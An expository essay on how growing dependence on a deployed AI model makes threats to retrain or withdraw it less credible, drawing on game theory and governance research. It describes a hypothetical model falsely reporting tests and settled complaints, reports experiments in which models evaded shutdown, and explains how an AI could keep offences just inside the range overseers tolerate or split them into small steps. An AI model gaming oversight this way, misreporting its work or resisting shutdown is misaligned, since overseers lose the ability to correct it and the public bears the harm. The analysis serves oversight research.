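# How dependence on deployed AI weakens the threat to retrain or withdraw it

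## What is the worry, and what counts as a sanction on an AI system?

An AI system in public use remains, in principle, under the control of its *overseers*, the parties who can change it or take it away. Its developer can retrain it or stop serving it, a large customer can cancel the contract, and a government can order either of them to act. A *sanction* is a loss that an overseer imposes on an AI system, or on the company behind it, in response to misconduct. The sanctions that matter most here are retraining, restriction and *withdrawal*, which means taking a deployed model out of use for some or all users. The worry is that the threat of these sanctions can become empty as more people depend on the system, and that this can happen well before the system can resist.

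Suppose that one model handles most of a country's customer service and also writes and maintains much of its software. Auditors find that it has logged software tests it never ran and marked complaints as settled when no one had dealt with them. The developer could stop serving the model that evening. But banks and hospitals have built their help lines on it, the staff who used to answer the phones have left, and it maintains many programs that no employee has ever read. Every customer wants the fault repaired without losing the model in the meantime. The regulator expects to be blamed for any disruption, so it asks for another report. Weeks later, the developer can still turn the model off, but it is still running and misreporting its work.

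### The argument

The reasoning behind the worry has four premises:

1. Overseers rely on the threat of sanctions for part of their control over AI systems and the companies that make them.
2. The *withdrawal cost* of a model (everything that overseers and users lose when it goes, including the cost of moving to something else) rises as people depend on it more.
3. Past some level of dependence, overseers will not pay that cost, even when they have established the misconduct.
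4. The system, its maker or its users can tell that the overseers will hold back, and some of them behave worse as a result.

A version of premise 1 appears in *Safety Cases* (2024), which sets out ways for a developer to argue that a powerful AI system is safe. One is to argue that the risk of being caught deters the system from attempting anything unacceptable. For this to work, it must make sense to describe the system as having preferences, there must be some chance of catching it, and it must suffer a penalty if caught. Better monitoring improves only the chance of catching it, so the argument fails if overseers will not impose the penalty.

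Premise 3 is less obvious than it looks, because dependence increases both the losses from withdrawing a model and the damage the model can do if it misbehaves, since more people are exposed to its faults. Overseers will hold back only where the losses from withdrawal exceed the damage from misbehavior. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) turned this comparison into a formal test of whether a threatened sanction is credible, meaning that whoever made the threat would still find it worth carrying out when the time came.

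Premise 4 covers several parties and may hold for some but not others. A company that expects its model to stay in service whatever happens may spend less on finding faults. Economists call this moral hazard when banks count on a rescue. The overseers' reluctance might not affect the model's own conduct at all. But a model that behaved well only because its overseers could withdraw it would have a reason to change once so many people used it that withdrawal had become unlikely. Even if premise 4 were false for everyone, premises 2 and 3 would still imply that a model with a known fault stays in use.

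### Resistance and reluctance

A sanction can fail through resistance, when the target prevents the overseer from imposing it, for instance by disabling the shutdown mechanism or running copies of itself elsewhere. It can also fail through reluctance, when the overseer could impose the sanction but chooses not to. The four premises concern only reluctance.

Inability and reluctance to sanction an AI system often appear together. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), which considers how legal rules could bind AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), lists both among the obstacles to punishing them. Agents more capable than humans may be impossible to disable or destroy, and developers and users may not want to build in sanctions that could cost them economic opportunities. That reluctance arises at the design stage, before anyone depends on the product. The reluctance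 discussed here arises later, once people depend on the product, and is more widespread because customers share it.

Much of the writing on shutdown is about whether AI systems would resist it. The best-known argument is that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so capable systems will tend to avoid being turned off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argued that this needs more assumptions than its supporters have supplied, because a system may have several goals at once and respect for human preferences could outweigh self-preservation. Thorstad also discussed an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, evaded shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time.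 Telling the models to comply cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The most emphatic wording cut Grok 4's rate to 2%. A Google DeepMind team then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them how to comply. Thorstad concluded that such results fall far short of showing that AI systems would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake.

These models date from 2025, and the dispute may look different for later ones. The argument from dependence does not require settling the dispute, because even a model that obeyed every shutdown request would stay in service if nobody issued one.

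Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, described how an organisation may keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to the machines, yet find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They did not think this inevitable. Independent fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and rehearsed switchover procedures all make an interruption less disruptive. On their account, the organisation's practical ability to reverse the delegation is what matters, whatever its formal rights.

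The distinction also matters for legislation. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, July 2026) announces a bill that would require the makers of the strongest AI systems to keep a working means of slowing, pausing or switching off each one. This would ensure that developers are able to impose a sanction, but would not make them more willing to do so. The bill would also authorise the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. That might help if developers were reluctant because of their own losses, which the Secretary does not bear, but it would help less if the obstacle were disruption to the public, because the Secretary would have to answer for it.

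### Earlier statements of the idea

The idea is much older than present AI systems. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), in a passage that Nicholas Carr quoted on Edge, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that a computer becomes indispensable to a structure once it is so enmeshed in it that it "can no longer be factored out without fatally impairing the whole structure". Weizenbaum added that this was virtually a tautology, and it is, since "indispensable" means that a part can't be safely removed. But the claim that a given system has reached that condition, or is on the way to it, needs evidence.

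Sourbut's essay *Can't we just unplug it?* grew out of a meeting at the British foreign ministry, where officials had asked whether people could simply unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. Sourbut set aside the question of whether a system would have a motive to resist, calling it a separate one, and asked what makes any system hard to turn off. The answer was a list of six properties, any one of which may be enough:

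- rapidity: the system gains power faster than people can react;
- imperceptibility: people do not notice its power, or its harmful ends, in time;
- robustness: it has no single point of failure;
- dependence: other valuable things rest on it;
- defence: it can ward off or deter attempts to disable it;
- expansionism: it replicates or grows.

On dependence, Sourbut compared AI systems to firms that are *too big to fail*, a phrase usually applied to banks whose collapse would do so much damage that governments are expected to prevent it. Sourbut took the phrase to mean "too big to be permitted to fail without substantial collateral damage", and argued that such damage makes unplugging a system less attractive to whoever is deciding. It also gives the owners of whatever would be damaged a reason to oppose the decision. Sourbut therefore asked who the "we" in "can't we just unplug it" would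 be, and compared the resulting quarrel to climate policy, where people struggle to act together even though the risk is relatively clear.

Sourbut expected collateral damage to be the first of these obstacles to appear in AI, and thought the pressure to keep systems running might come as much from emotional dependence and misplaced concern for the systems' welfare as from economic need. If so, counting the businesses that rely on a model will understate the opposition to withdrawing it.

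*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that dependence on AI reinforces itself. Once AI-managed operations set the pace in an industry, firms need more AI to keep up, and a firm that goes back to human managers is immediately at a disadvantage. The paper compares such AI systems to power grids, "which cannot be shut off without immense costs". The comparison fits the cost of a shutdown, but a grid is a single network with no ready replacement, whereas several companies sell AI models that can do much the same work.

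### The ladder of sanctions

So far "sanction" has mostly meant turning a model off, but overseers have many milder options. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the measures a developer can take when a deployed model turns out to be dangerous into five groups, which run roughly from the narrowest to the most drastic.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on users | Block particular people or groups; keep access only for an approved list |
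| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications |
| Limits on capability | Filter outputs; shorten the text a model can take in at once; train out a dangerous capability |
| Limits on use | Forbid high-stakes applications; cut the model off from tools such as web browsing |
| Shutdown | Pull the model from the market; cut its power; destroy it; bar its return until an independent review approves |

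Retraining belongs in the middle of this ladder, among the limits on capability. O'Brien and colleagues were describing responses to incidents, not punishments, and some of their measures are only loosely sanctions on an AI system. Blocking an abusive user, for example, mainly penalises the user. Their framework also assumes that the developer still controls access to the model. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can run a copy, and most of the measures on the ladder become unenforceable.

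They meant developers to combine these measures to contain a danger with the least disruption to users. In one of their invented scenarios, a company responds to misuse by capping the number of prompts per hour for everyone except approved customers in safety-critical work, such as emergency services. The exemption makes the cap much easier to impose, but it also leaves the model running as before where a fault would do the most harm.

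O'Brien and colleagues warned that shutdown, the most severe sanction, is more likely than a targeted restriction to break the applications that customers have built and to send those customers to a competitor. They expected the problem to worsen as models gained more users and moved into more sensitive work, with customers, shareholders and possibly regulators discouraging developers from acting. They gave two examples of quick withdrawals. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta took down Galactica, a language model that produced falsehoods, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it, so these cases show only that companies will withdraw a model when the disruption is small. The warning about deeply integrated models was a forecast. By June 2026 the number of users had at least become an argument against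 withdrawal. When a US government directive led Anthropic to disable two of its models, the company complied but objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", in a statement that Lee quoted for the software firm ServiceNow.

Other lists add penalties that O'Brien and colleagues left out. Thompson mentions fines, caps on electricity and computing power, and the forfeiture of a bond posted for good behaviour. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) drew on competition law to propose a scale of exclusion for AI agents that collude in a market, from confinement to low-value dealings, to temporary removal, to a permanent ban. They also pointed out that a developer could easily evade these penalties. If a regulator bans "Model A", its maker can release "Model A.1" with 1% of its parameters changed,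 and no accepted standard settles whether that is the same model. An overseer who fears the consequences of a real withdrawal might even welcome the relabelling, because the ban would formally take effect while the service continued.

### Deterrence and correction

A sanction can serve as *deterrence* and as *correction*. It deters when the prospect of it prevents misconduct by making the expected consequences unattractive. It corrects when it stops or repairs a faulty system, whether or not the prospect of it had influenced the system beforehand. Both are weaker when withdrawing the system would be very disruptive. A company or an AI system that can expect its overseers to hold back has less to lose by misconduct. When overseers do find a fault, they leave the model in service because of the disruption that stopping it would cause. Correction has failed in the case of the misreporting model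 even if no threat could have changed its behaviour.

It is unclear whether threats deter AI systems at all. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that fines and imprisonment work on people because people value money and freedom, which AI agents do not value by default. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports a simulated society in which AI agents could commit crimes and be sanctioned for them. Most of the sanctioned agents offended again, and the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. But 54 of the 57 sanctions went to a single agent, Anchor, which was instructed to create conflict and whose written reasoning treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as something to avoid. The results therefore mostly describe one agent with unusual instructions. They support the modest conclusion that deterrence depends on what an agent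 is set to pursue, but they do not show how an agent with ordinary commercial instructions would respond.

If threats have little effect on AI systems, premise 4 has to rest on the companies and users behind them, who are still subject to courts, contracts and liability. Oversight then depends more on correction, and an overseer's reluctance to withdraw a faulty model matters more, because fear of withdrawal was not restraining the model. Developers could try to restore deterrence by designing agents that value their own freedom. *Governing AI Agents* warns against this because such agents would also have an incentive to resist being shut down.

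## When is a threatened sanction credible?

Whether the threat of withdrawal deters misconduct depends on what overseers would do after the misconduct, when withdrawal can no longer prevent it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) distinguished threats that only tell the other side what the threatener would do anyway from threats to do something the threatener would have no incentive to do. A shop makes the first kind when it warns a competitor that it will match any price cut. An example of the second is a union's threat to hold a costly strike over a few cents in wages. If the employer refuses to pay, a strike would hurt both sides, so the union would do better not to strike, and the employer knows this.

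As dependence on a model grows, the developer's threat to withdraw it can become a bluff. A developer that threatens to withdraw a little-used chatbot would do so even if it had made no threat. Once banks and hospitals run their help lines on the model, the developer would much rather avoid withdrawing it.

Schelling thought that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the person making it more than the target. For example, the driver of a new car can threaten to hit an old one. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so it is too large only when its size makes it hard to believe, as prison for overtime parking would be. A threat to withdraw a widely used model over a minor fault is hard to believe for the same reason.

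*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers whether states could deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. It counts a threat as credible only if whoever makes it has both the means and the will to carry it out. Dependence on a deployed AI reduces the will to retrain or withdraw it.

Vague rules make a threatened sanction even less credible. Schelling pointed out that if the limits of tolerable conduct are unclear, both sides will have an interest in deciding that no one has crossed them. A regulator is in this position if it responds to a misreporting model by asking for another report, or if it bans a model by name and then accepts a nearly identical version under a new name.

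### Reasoning backwards from the last decision

The economist Reinhard Selten formalized the idea of a threat that is not credible. Kreps and Wilson (1982) explained it with a game in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*. A firm is deciding whether to enter a monopolist's market. If it enters, the monopolist can share the market, for a payoff of 0, or start a price war, for a payoff of −1. Suppose the monopolist plans to respond to entry with a price war, and the firm expects this and stays out. These plans form a Nash equilibrium, because neither side could do better by changing only its own plan. But the threat is not credible, because if the firm did enter, the monopolist would do better by sharing the market.

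Selten excluded the bluff by requiring each player's plan to be the best one available from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never expect to reach. This requirement is called subgame perfection. To apply it, one works out what the last player to move would choose, takes that choice as given, and moves back to the decision before it.

The method can give surprising results. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) recounts Selten's best-known example. A chain has a shop in each of 20 towns and faces one possible rival in each. The rivals decide in turn whether to enter, and each can see what happened before. In each town, the chain earns 5 if the rival stays out, 2 if the chain shares the market and 0 if it fights. The rival earns 1 if it stays out, 2 if it enters and the chain shares the market, and 0 if it enters and the chain fights.

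In the last of the 20 towns, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market, and the last rival will enter whatever happened earlier. Fighting in the 19th town therefore gains the chain nothing, so it shares there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. All 20 rivals enter and the chain never fights. Selten called this a paradox because the argument is valid, but fighting the first few rivals to deter the rest still seems sensible. Applied to AI, the argument would mean that an overseer who loses by each withdrawal never withdraws anything, however many future cases it has to consider.

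Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found a related problem in public policy. Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. Its best plan is to announce that it will never build flood defences there, since people who believed this would live elsewhere. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the better choice. People foresee this and build anyway, and the government then builds the defences. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is best in advance but no longer best when it has to be carried out.

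Kydland and Prescott stressed that the officials need not be short-sighted. The officials may weigh every future consequence of building the dam, but they have no reason to weigh how the expectation of their decision influenced people who have already built. Patent policy has the same inconsistency, because once an invention exists it would be more efficient to let everyone use it. Few people recommend abolishing patents on those grounds, so governments can sometimes keep to a plan even when abandoning it would be more efficient at the moment of decision.

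Companies that build on an AI model are in a similar position to the householders. A regulator might do best to announce that it will withdraw any model that falsifies its records, so that customers keep an alternative ready. If customers do not believe the announcement, they will not prepare an alternative, and their dependence on the model will then make withdrawal disruptive and therefore unattractive to the regulator.

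### Thompson's sanctions game

Thompson used backward reasoning to analyze a game between humans and a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare. The AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. The AI moves first and either buys or steals it. If it steals, the humans either do nothing or impose a sanction that harms them as well. The AI is too weak to escape the sanction, so only the humans' reluctance could stop them from imposing it.

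| What happens | AI's payoff | Humans' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The AI trades | E | their best outcome |
| The AI steals and the humans do nothing | S | −H |
| The AI steals and the humans sanction it | −P | −C |

H is the harm from an unpunished theft, and C is the cost to the humans of imposing the sanction. Thompson assumed that S is greater than E and that E is greater than −P, meaning the AI would most like to steal without punishment but would rather trade than steal and suffer the sanction. Thompson left open whether C or H is larger.

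The humans decide last, so the solution begins with their choice. The threat is credible only if C is less than H, meaning that imposing the sanction would harm the humans less than doing nothing. In that case they sanction a theft. The AI foresees this, compares E with −P, and trades. If C is greater than H, the humans do nothing. The AI foresees that, compares E with S, and steals.

Suppose S is 10, E is 6, P is 20 and H is 5. When C is 2, the AI gets 6 by trading or −20 by stealing, so it trades. When C is 20, it gets 6 by trading or 10 by stealing, so it steals. Raising P to 1,000 would not change this second result, because the humans would still not impose the penalty.

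Thompson concluded that humans might sensibly tolerate some harm from AI, just as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. The same reasoning applies to an AI that uses fraud or blackmail, seeks political power, or pollutes as a by-product of its work. It also supports modest optimism, because even an AI with no concern for people would obey the law if credible sanctions made obedience the best way to achieve its goals.

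In later versions of the model, Thompson removed the threat of sanctions by making the AI too strong for any government to punish. The opening game shows that an AI can steal without being punished even if it is weaker than that.

This result depends on some strong simplifications. It assumes that both sides know all the payoffs, that they meet only once, and that the humans act as a single player. In practice, a developer that withdraws a model loses revenue, while much of the harm from leaving it in service may fall on people who are not the developer's customers. The developer could therefore tolerate misconduct that a government would not.

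### The range of tolerated offences

When the humans in Thompson's game impose the sanction, they also get their zinc back, so it makes sense to compare C with H. Much of the harm from a faulty AI model cannot be undone this way. For example, withdrawing a model that marked neglected complaints as settled would not give customers back the weeks they lost.

The following extension, which is not Thompson's, allows for this. The overseer cannot undo past harm by acting now, so that harm should not affect the decision. Withdrawal still stops some future harm, F, and makes others more likely to believe the overseer next time, which has some value, R. Schelling referred to this gain in credibility when he wrote of the long-run value of a fulfilled threat. The overseer withdraws the model only if C is less than F + R.

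Suppose F is 4 and R is 1, so the benefits total 5. When C is 2, the overseer withdraws the model. When C is 20, the overseer leaves it in service, although the offence and the evidence are the same. But if the model does something much worse, so that F is 50, the benefits total 51 and the overseer withdraws it even when C is 20.

Rising withdrawal cost therefore creates a range of offences that the overseer will tolerate, though it does not make the model immune to withdrawal for worse ones. With R fixed at 1, an overseer facing a cost of 2 tolerates offences with F up to 1, and an overseer facing a cost of 20 tolerates offences with F up to 19. A company or an AI system that understood this would have no reason to fear withdrawal for offences inside the range, and good reason not to go beyond it.

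Thompson found a similar pattern when an AI is too strong to punish but humans can still move their production to a rival AI's territory. The AI may then "skim", taking little enough that people stay. It does so only if it is patient enough that the future takings it would lose by driving people away outweigh the extra it could seize at once. In both cases, the AI's gains stop at the point where humans would act.

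The numerical example holds F constant while C rises, which will often be wrong. If ten times as many people use a model and its fault harms each of them as much as before, F rises from 4 to 40. If C also rises tenfold, from 2 to 20, the overseer still withdraws the model, because 41 is more than 20. The tolerated range widens only for offences whose harm grows more slowly than C. The argument from dependence therefore holds only if C rises faster than the number of users, or if the fault does not affect everyone.

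F is also an estimate. A 1% chance of a disaster with a loss of 5,000 gives an F of 50, the same as a certain loss of 50. If the overseer thinks the chance is only 0.1%, F falls to 5 and the model stays in service. An overseer who dreads the disruption has a motive to prefer the lower figure. The upper limit of the tolerated range is therefore most reliable when the harm is obvious and least reliable for severe but speculative disasters, the kind that most worries people who work on AI safety.

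A patient offender might also break a serious offence into pieces. Schelling observed that if retaliation comes only "in the large economy size", the target can proceed in small steps and never commit the dramatic act that would trigger it. *Refining MAIM* calls this "salami slicing" and raises it as a problem for any rule against fully automated AI research, because each release of AI models speeds up research a little more and no single release clearly crosses the line.

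In the example, an AI could split an offence with an F of 50 into ten steps of 5, each well inside the tolerated range. This would fool only an overseer who judged each step separately. An overseer who saw where the steps were leading would count the remaining steps as part of F, since withdrawal would stop those too.

### How likely the sanction has to be

In Thompson's game the AI knows for certain whether the humans will act. A real company or AI system would have to guess. Let q be the probability that it assigns to receiving the sanction if it offends. It then expects S with probability 1 − q and a loss of P with probability q, which is worth (1 − q)S − qP on average. Complying is worth E. Complying is at least as good when

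q ≥ (S − E)/(S + P).

With S at 10 and E at 6, as before, the result depends on the size of the sanction:

| Loss if sanctioned (P) | Probability of sanction needed for compliance |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 1 | 36% |

A severe sanction can therefore deter even if overseers usually hold back. With P at 20, they need to act only about one time in eight. If fear of disruption limits them to a sanction with P at 1, they have to impose it nearly three times as often. Whether they could do so depends on how much less the milder sanction harms them.

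The probability q is the chance that anyone detects the offence multiplied by the chance that the overseer then acts. If auditors catch half of all offences, the overseer must act on 27% of detected cases to deter when P is 20, and on 73% when P is 1. If auditors catch only 30% of offences, a sanction with P at 1 cannot deter, because punishing every detected offence would bring q to only 30%, below the 36% required. Better auditing can therefore make up for some of the overseer's reluctance to act.

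A greater temptation also raises the required probability. If an unpunished offence were worth 100 instead of 10, that probability would rise to 78% even with P at 20. *Refining MAIM* doubts that the threat of sabotage would stop a state that expected superintelligence to bring world dominance, because the temptation would be so great and sabotage would probably only delay the project.

The calculation also assumes a target that weighs gains against losses, as companies usually do and AI systems may not.

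### Uncertainty and reputation

Because q depends on what the company believes, an overseer can benefit when the company can't tell whether it would carry out its threat. Suppose a company thinks that one regulator in five would withdraw a faulty model whatever the disruption, and that the other four would back down. If detection is certain, q is 20%, above the 13% needed when P is 20. The company therefore complies, even though its own regulator would probably back down.

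When the same overseer faces many cases, a far smaller suspicion that it would willingly carry out its threat can be enough to deter. Kreps and Wilson modified Selten's chain-store game so that rivals suspect the monopolist might enjoy a price war. A rival that enters gains b if the monopolist gives way and loses 1 − b if it fights. With b at one half, a rival facing a one-off decision stays out only if it sees at least a 50% chance of a fight. But with more than ten markets to come, a suspicion of one in a thousand keeps rivals away.

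The suspicion matters so much because it gives an ordinary monopolist a reason to imitate a belligerent one. If the monopolist gives way once, it reveals that it dislikes fighting, and every later rival enters. A price war costs it 1 now but protects a profit of more than 1 in each later market. It would therefore fight any rival that entered, and rivals who understand this stay out. It begins to give way only near the end, when few markets remain to protect.

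Trockel calculates that, across the 20 towns, the chain can earn more by fighting early rivals than by sharing the market. If it fights seven rivals and earns nothing, and the next nine stay away, it earns 45. Sharing the market in all 20 towns would have earned it 40.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached the same conclusion with a somewhat different model. They also found that as the rivals' doubts shrink towards zero, price wars become vanishingly rare but the deterrent effect remains. So if overseers have seldom withdrawn a widely used AI model, they may have been unwilling to, or developers may have believed the threat and behaved accordingly.

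A reputation increases R for the overseer of an AI model. If C is 20 and F is 4, withdrawal is worthwhile only if R exceeds 16. If deterring a future offence saves the overseer 2, it must expect to deter at least nine. A regulator that supervises a whole industry for many years could reasonably expect that, but a hospital with a single contract could not. Schelling similarly argued that an insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than a private driver can, because the company has a reputation to maintain for future accidents.

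### When reputation is not enough

An overseer who cares little about the future gains little from having its later threats believed. In Kreps and Wilson's model, reputation fails completely, and a monopolist gives way to the first rival, if it values a payoff in the next round at less than 1/(a + 1) of the same payoff today, where a is what keeping a rival out is worth. If a is 2, the threshold is one third. An official who expects to leave office within months might be in this position, and so might a developer that would not survive the revenue lost by withdrawing its AI.

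A threat is less credible when carrying it out would greatly harm the party making it, just as it is when that party is impatient. According to Milgrom and Roberts, even if a firm faced an endless series of rivals and a single price war would convince all of them, a reputation could form only if the future gains exceeded the loss from that war for at least some firms. Withdrawing a model could be so disruptive that no amount of future obedience would make up for it.

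A reputation built on easy withdrawals may also do little to make a threat credible. In these models a price war costs the monopolist the same in every market, but the loss from withdrawing an AI model, C, changes as people come to depend on it. When C is 2 and F + R is 5, a reluctant regulator withdraws the model just as a determined one would, so observers can't tell which kind they are dealing with. A long record of withdrawing little-used models therefore gives them almost no evidence of what a regulator will do when C is 20. To build a reputation that covers such cases, the regulator would have to withdraw a model that a reluctant one would have left in use.

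Backing down, by contrast, can reveal a lot. In the equilibrium that Kreps and Wilson described, one concession convinces every later rival that the monopolist is weak, and nothing it does afterwards changes their minds. They admitted that this assumption was somewhat arbitrary and that the equilibrium would also hold with less rigid beliefs. A new government or a new law might give an overseer a fresh start. Schelling thought that someone about to concede needs an excuse that reinterprets the original commitment in a way the other side finds persuasive. A regulator might say that it spared a model only because hospitals had no other system that month. But if developers can predict the excuse, it becomes a loophole and weakens the threat from the start.

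Selten's argument applies again if uncertainty about the overseer's costs gives way to common knowledge. Common knowledge is a demanding condition, because everyone must know the costs, know that everyone else knows them, and so on. Kreps and Wilson credited Milgrom with the observation that reputation can survive even when every rival knows that the monopolist is weak, provided they are unsure whether the others know it. But an overseer of a heavily used model may have trouble keeping its costs uncertain, since the model's customers have good reason to explain in public how badly a withdrawal would hurt them.

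The cases also have to be visible. Schelling noted that people can stake their reputation on a threat only if others know both what they threatened and how the matter ended. A regulator that settles with a developer in private gains no credibility with other developers, even if the settlement is tough.

Developers can also have reputations to protect. Kreps and Wilson analysed a version of their game in which each side is unsure how much the other can bear. Both may then keep fighting at a loss, each hoping the other will give in first, even when it is almost certain at the outset that neither gains from a fight. A developer that answers to many governments might resist one of them to discourage similar demands from the rest. The regulator could then have to withdraw the model and accept all the resulting losses, even though both sides had expected the threat to settle the dispute.

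## Why does withdrawing a model cost more as dependence grows?

When a fault harms every user of a model, dependence protects the model only if the withdrawal cost, C, grows faster than the number of users. Withdrawal must therefore harm each customer more than before, which can happen as customers build more of their work around the model and lose the ability to manage without it.

### Service lost and the cost of moving

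Withdrawing a model harms a customer for as long as the customer goes without it or makes do with something worse. If the customer switches to another model or back to human staff, it also pays a one-time cost to choose the replacement, connect it, test it and train people to use it.

Suppose a company loses $10,000 a day without its model, and switching to an equally good one would take ten days and cost $200,000. If the withdrawal is permanent, the company loses $100,000 during the switch and pays $200,000 for it, or $300,000 in all. If the model will be back in five days, waiting costs only $50,000. Switching makes sense only if the withdrawal will last more than 30 days.

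Often nobody knows how long a suspension will last. A company that waits 15 days and then moves loses 25 days of service and pays for the move, for a total of $450,000. A suspension of uncertain length can therefore cost more than a permanent withdrawal announced at the start.

A two-hour outage provides some evidence about the daily loss but none about the cost of moving, because hardly anyone moves to another product for two hours. A long ban on one product, with rivals still on sale, provides more evidence about the cost of moving.

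### What raises the loss for each customer

A person who uses a model through a chat window can switch by opening a rival's website. A company whose software sends the model thousands of requests a day has more to redo if it switches. Its engineers have reworded their prompts (the written instructions a model receives) until this model followed them, and another model may interpret the same words differently. Other programs may also expect the model's answers in a fixed format.

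A small difference between models can matter a great deal when they run as agents, because errors accumulate over many steps. Suppose an agent has to complete 20 steps in a row to settle an insurance claim. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes 82% of claims without a mistake. A replacement that gets each step right 97% of the time completes only 54%. The company might have to redesign the whole process even though the two models perform almost equally well on any single step.

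A hospital or bank also has to test a replacement before relying on it, and a regulator may have to certify it. The tests cost money, and the customer goes without service until they are finished. If thousands of customers must switch in the same week, they compete for the same testers, engineers and computing capacity, so each pays more or waits longer. This is one way C can grow faster than the number of users.

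Some companies depend on a model they have never bought. A clinic may send its billing to a firm whose software runs on the model, and the clinic's backup supplier may use the same model. Such links are hard to trace. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) assembled a registry of 5,868 service failures at 30 providers of AI and related infrastructure. Of the longer disruptions that AI developers explained, 27% began at a cloud company the developer relied on. But 95% of the developers' status reports gave no cause. Employers may not know which AI tools their own staff use. According to Built In's *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It*, many employees use free chatbots at work even where company policy prohibits them.

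Users can also become attached to a model. In *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, an essay prompted by the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Kim described two of Kim's own studies. The first, a survey of 301 American adults, suggested that using an AI system made people feel close to it, rather than closeness leading them to use it, but a survey taken at one time is weak evidence about which came first. The second gives better evidence because it followed 234 university students in Singapore and found that habitual use predicted deeper attachment later. Kim concluded that people who use a system heavily will struggle to keep it switched off, but neither study tested that. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* examined Reddit discussions of a ChatGPT outage in December 2024 and found both emotional attachment and practical reliance, though people who post about an outage are probably more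 attached than most.

Finally, the developer loses revenue. Murphy-Hill (2026) and two co-authors, who studied the spread of AI coding tools at Microsoft, noted that a large organisation can spend millions of dollars a year on AI use. A developer deciding whether to withdraw its model would count all the revenue from departing customers as a loss. A government would count little of it, because those customers would either keep the money or pay it to a competitor.

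### Lost skills

The natural fallback for many AI systems is the people who used to do the work. If a company has dismissed them, it has to hire and train others. If they are still employed but out of practice, they may do the work worse than they did before the company adopted the AI. The company would then lose more by giving up the AI than it gained by adopting it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced software to point out possible growths. They compared procedures done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*,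 a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 of these procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

If AI caused the whole drop, a hospital that lost the software would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 than it did before adopting it. But the study did not assign doctors or patients at random. Doctors may have begun to use the software for certain kinds of patient, which would change the mix of unaided cases. The season or an existing trend could also have contributed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct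 evidence of lost skill among clinicians and treated the study's result as an early signal.

Other evidence suggests that working with AI doesn't always erode skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, called that study's findings reassuring. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond on customer-support agents who had worked with an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, they kept their faster pace, apparently because they had learned from using it. An assistant that suggests a better answer may teach the person who reads it, whereas software that draws a box around a growth may give a doctor less reason to search. If so, the loss of skill will vary from job to job, and the colonoscopy figure can't be generalized to other work.

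In software, part of the knowledge at risk is how a particular program works. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor almost tripled, while the number of reviewer comments per thousand lines fell by about half. Comments also became less frequent on code with no trace of AI use. Reviewers may have become more efficient, and comments are only a rough sign of understanding. But if people read each line less carefully, fewer of them will be able to repair the program after the AI that wrote it is withdrawn.

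### Who notices the loss

Those who lose from a withdrawal are easier to organise than those it protects. Suppose that withdrawing a model would cost 50 companies $2 million each and spare 10 million people an average of $20 of harm each. The total benefit would be $200 million, twice the total cost of $100 million. But each company would have good reason to hire lawyers and call ministers, while almost nobody would give up an afternoon to save $20.

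The companies also know that a withdrawal would affect them. They have contracts with the developer, which stands to lose revenue from all 50 and can bring them together. The people a withdrawal would protect often don't know who they are. A customer whose complaint the model falsely marked as settled may blame the company's staff, and someone who was spared this because the regulator acted will never know it.

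The people who lose from a withdrawal are not always few, since a chatbot may have millions of ordinary users. But those users notice at once when it disappears, and they know whom to blame. An official who weighs C against the harm that withdrawal would prevent is therefore likely to hear a full, perhaps exaggerated, account of C and only a partial account of the harm.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

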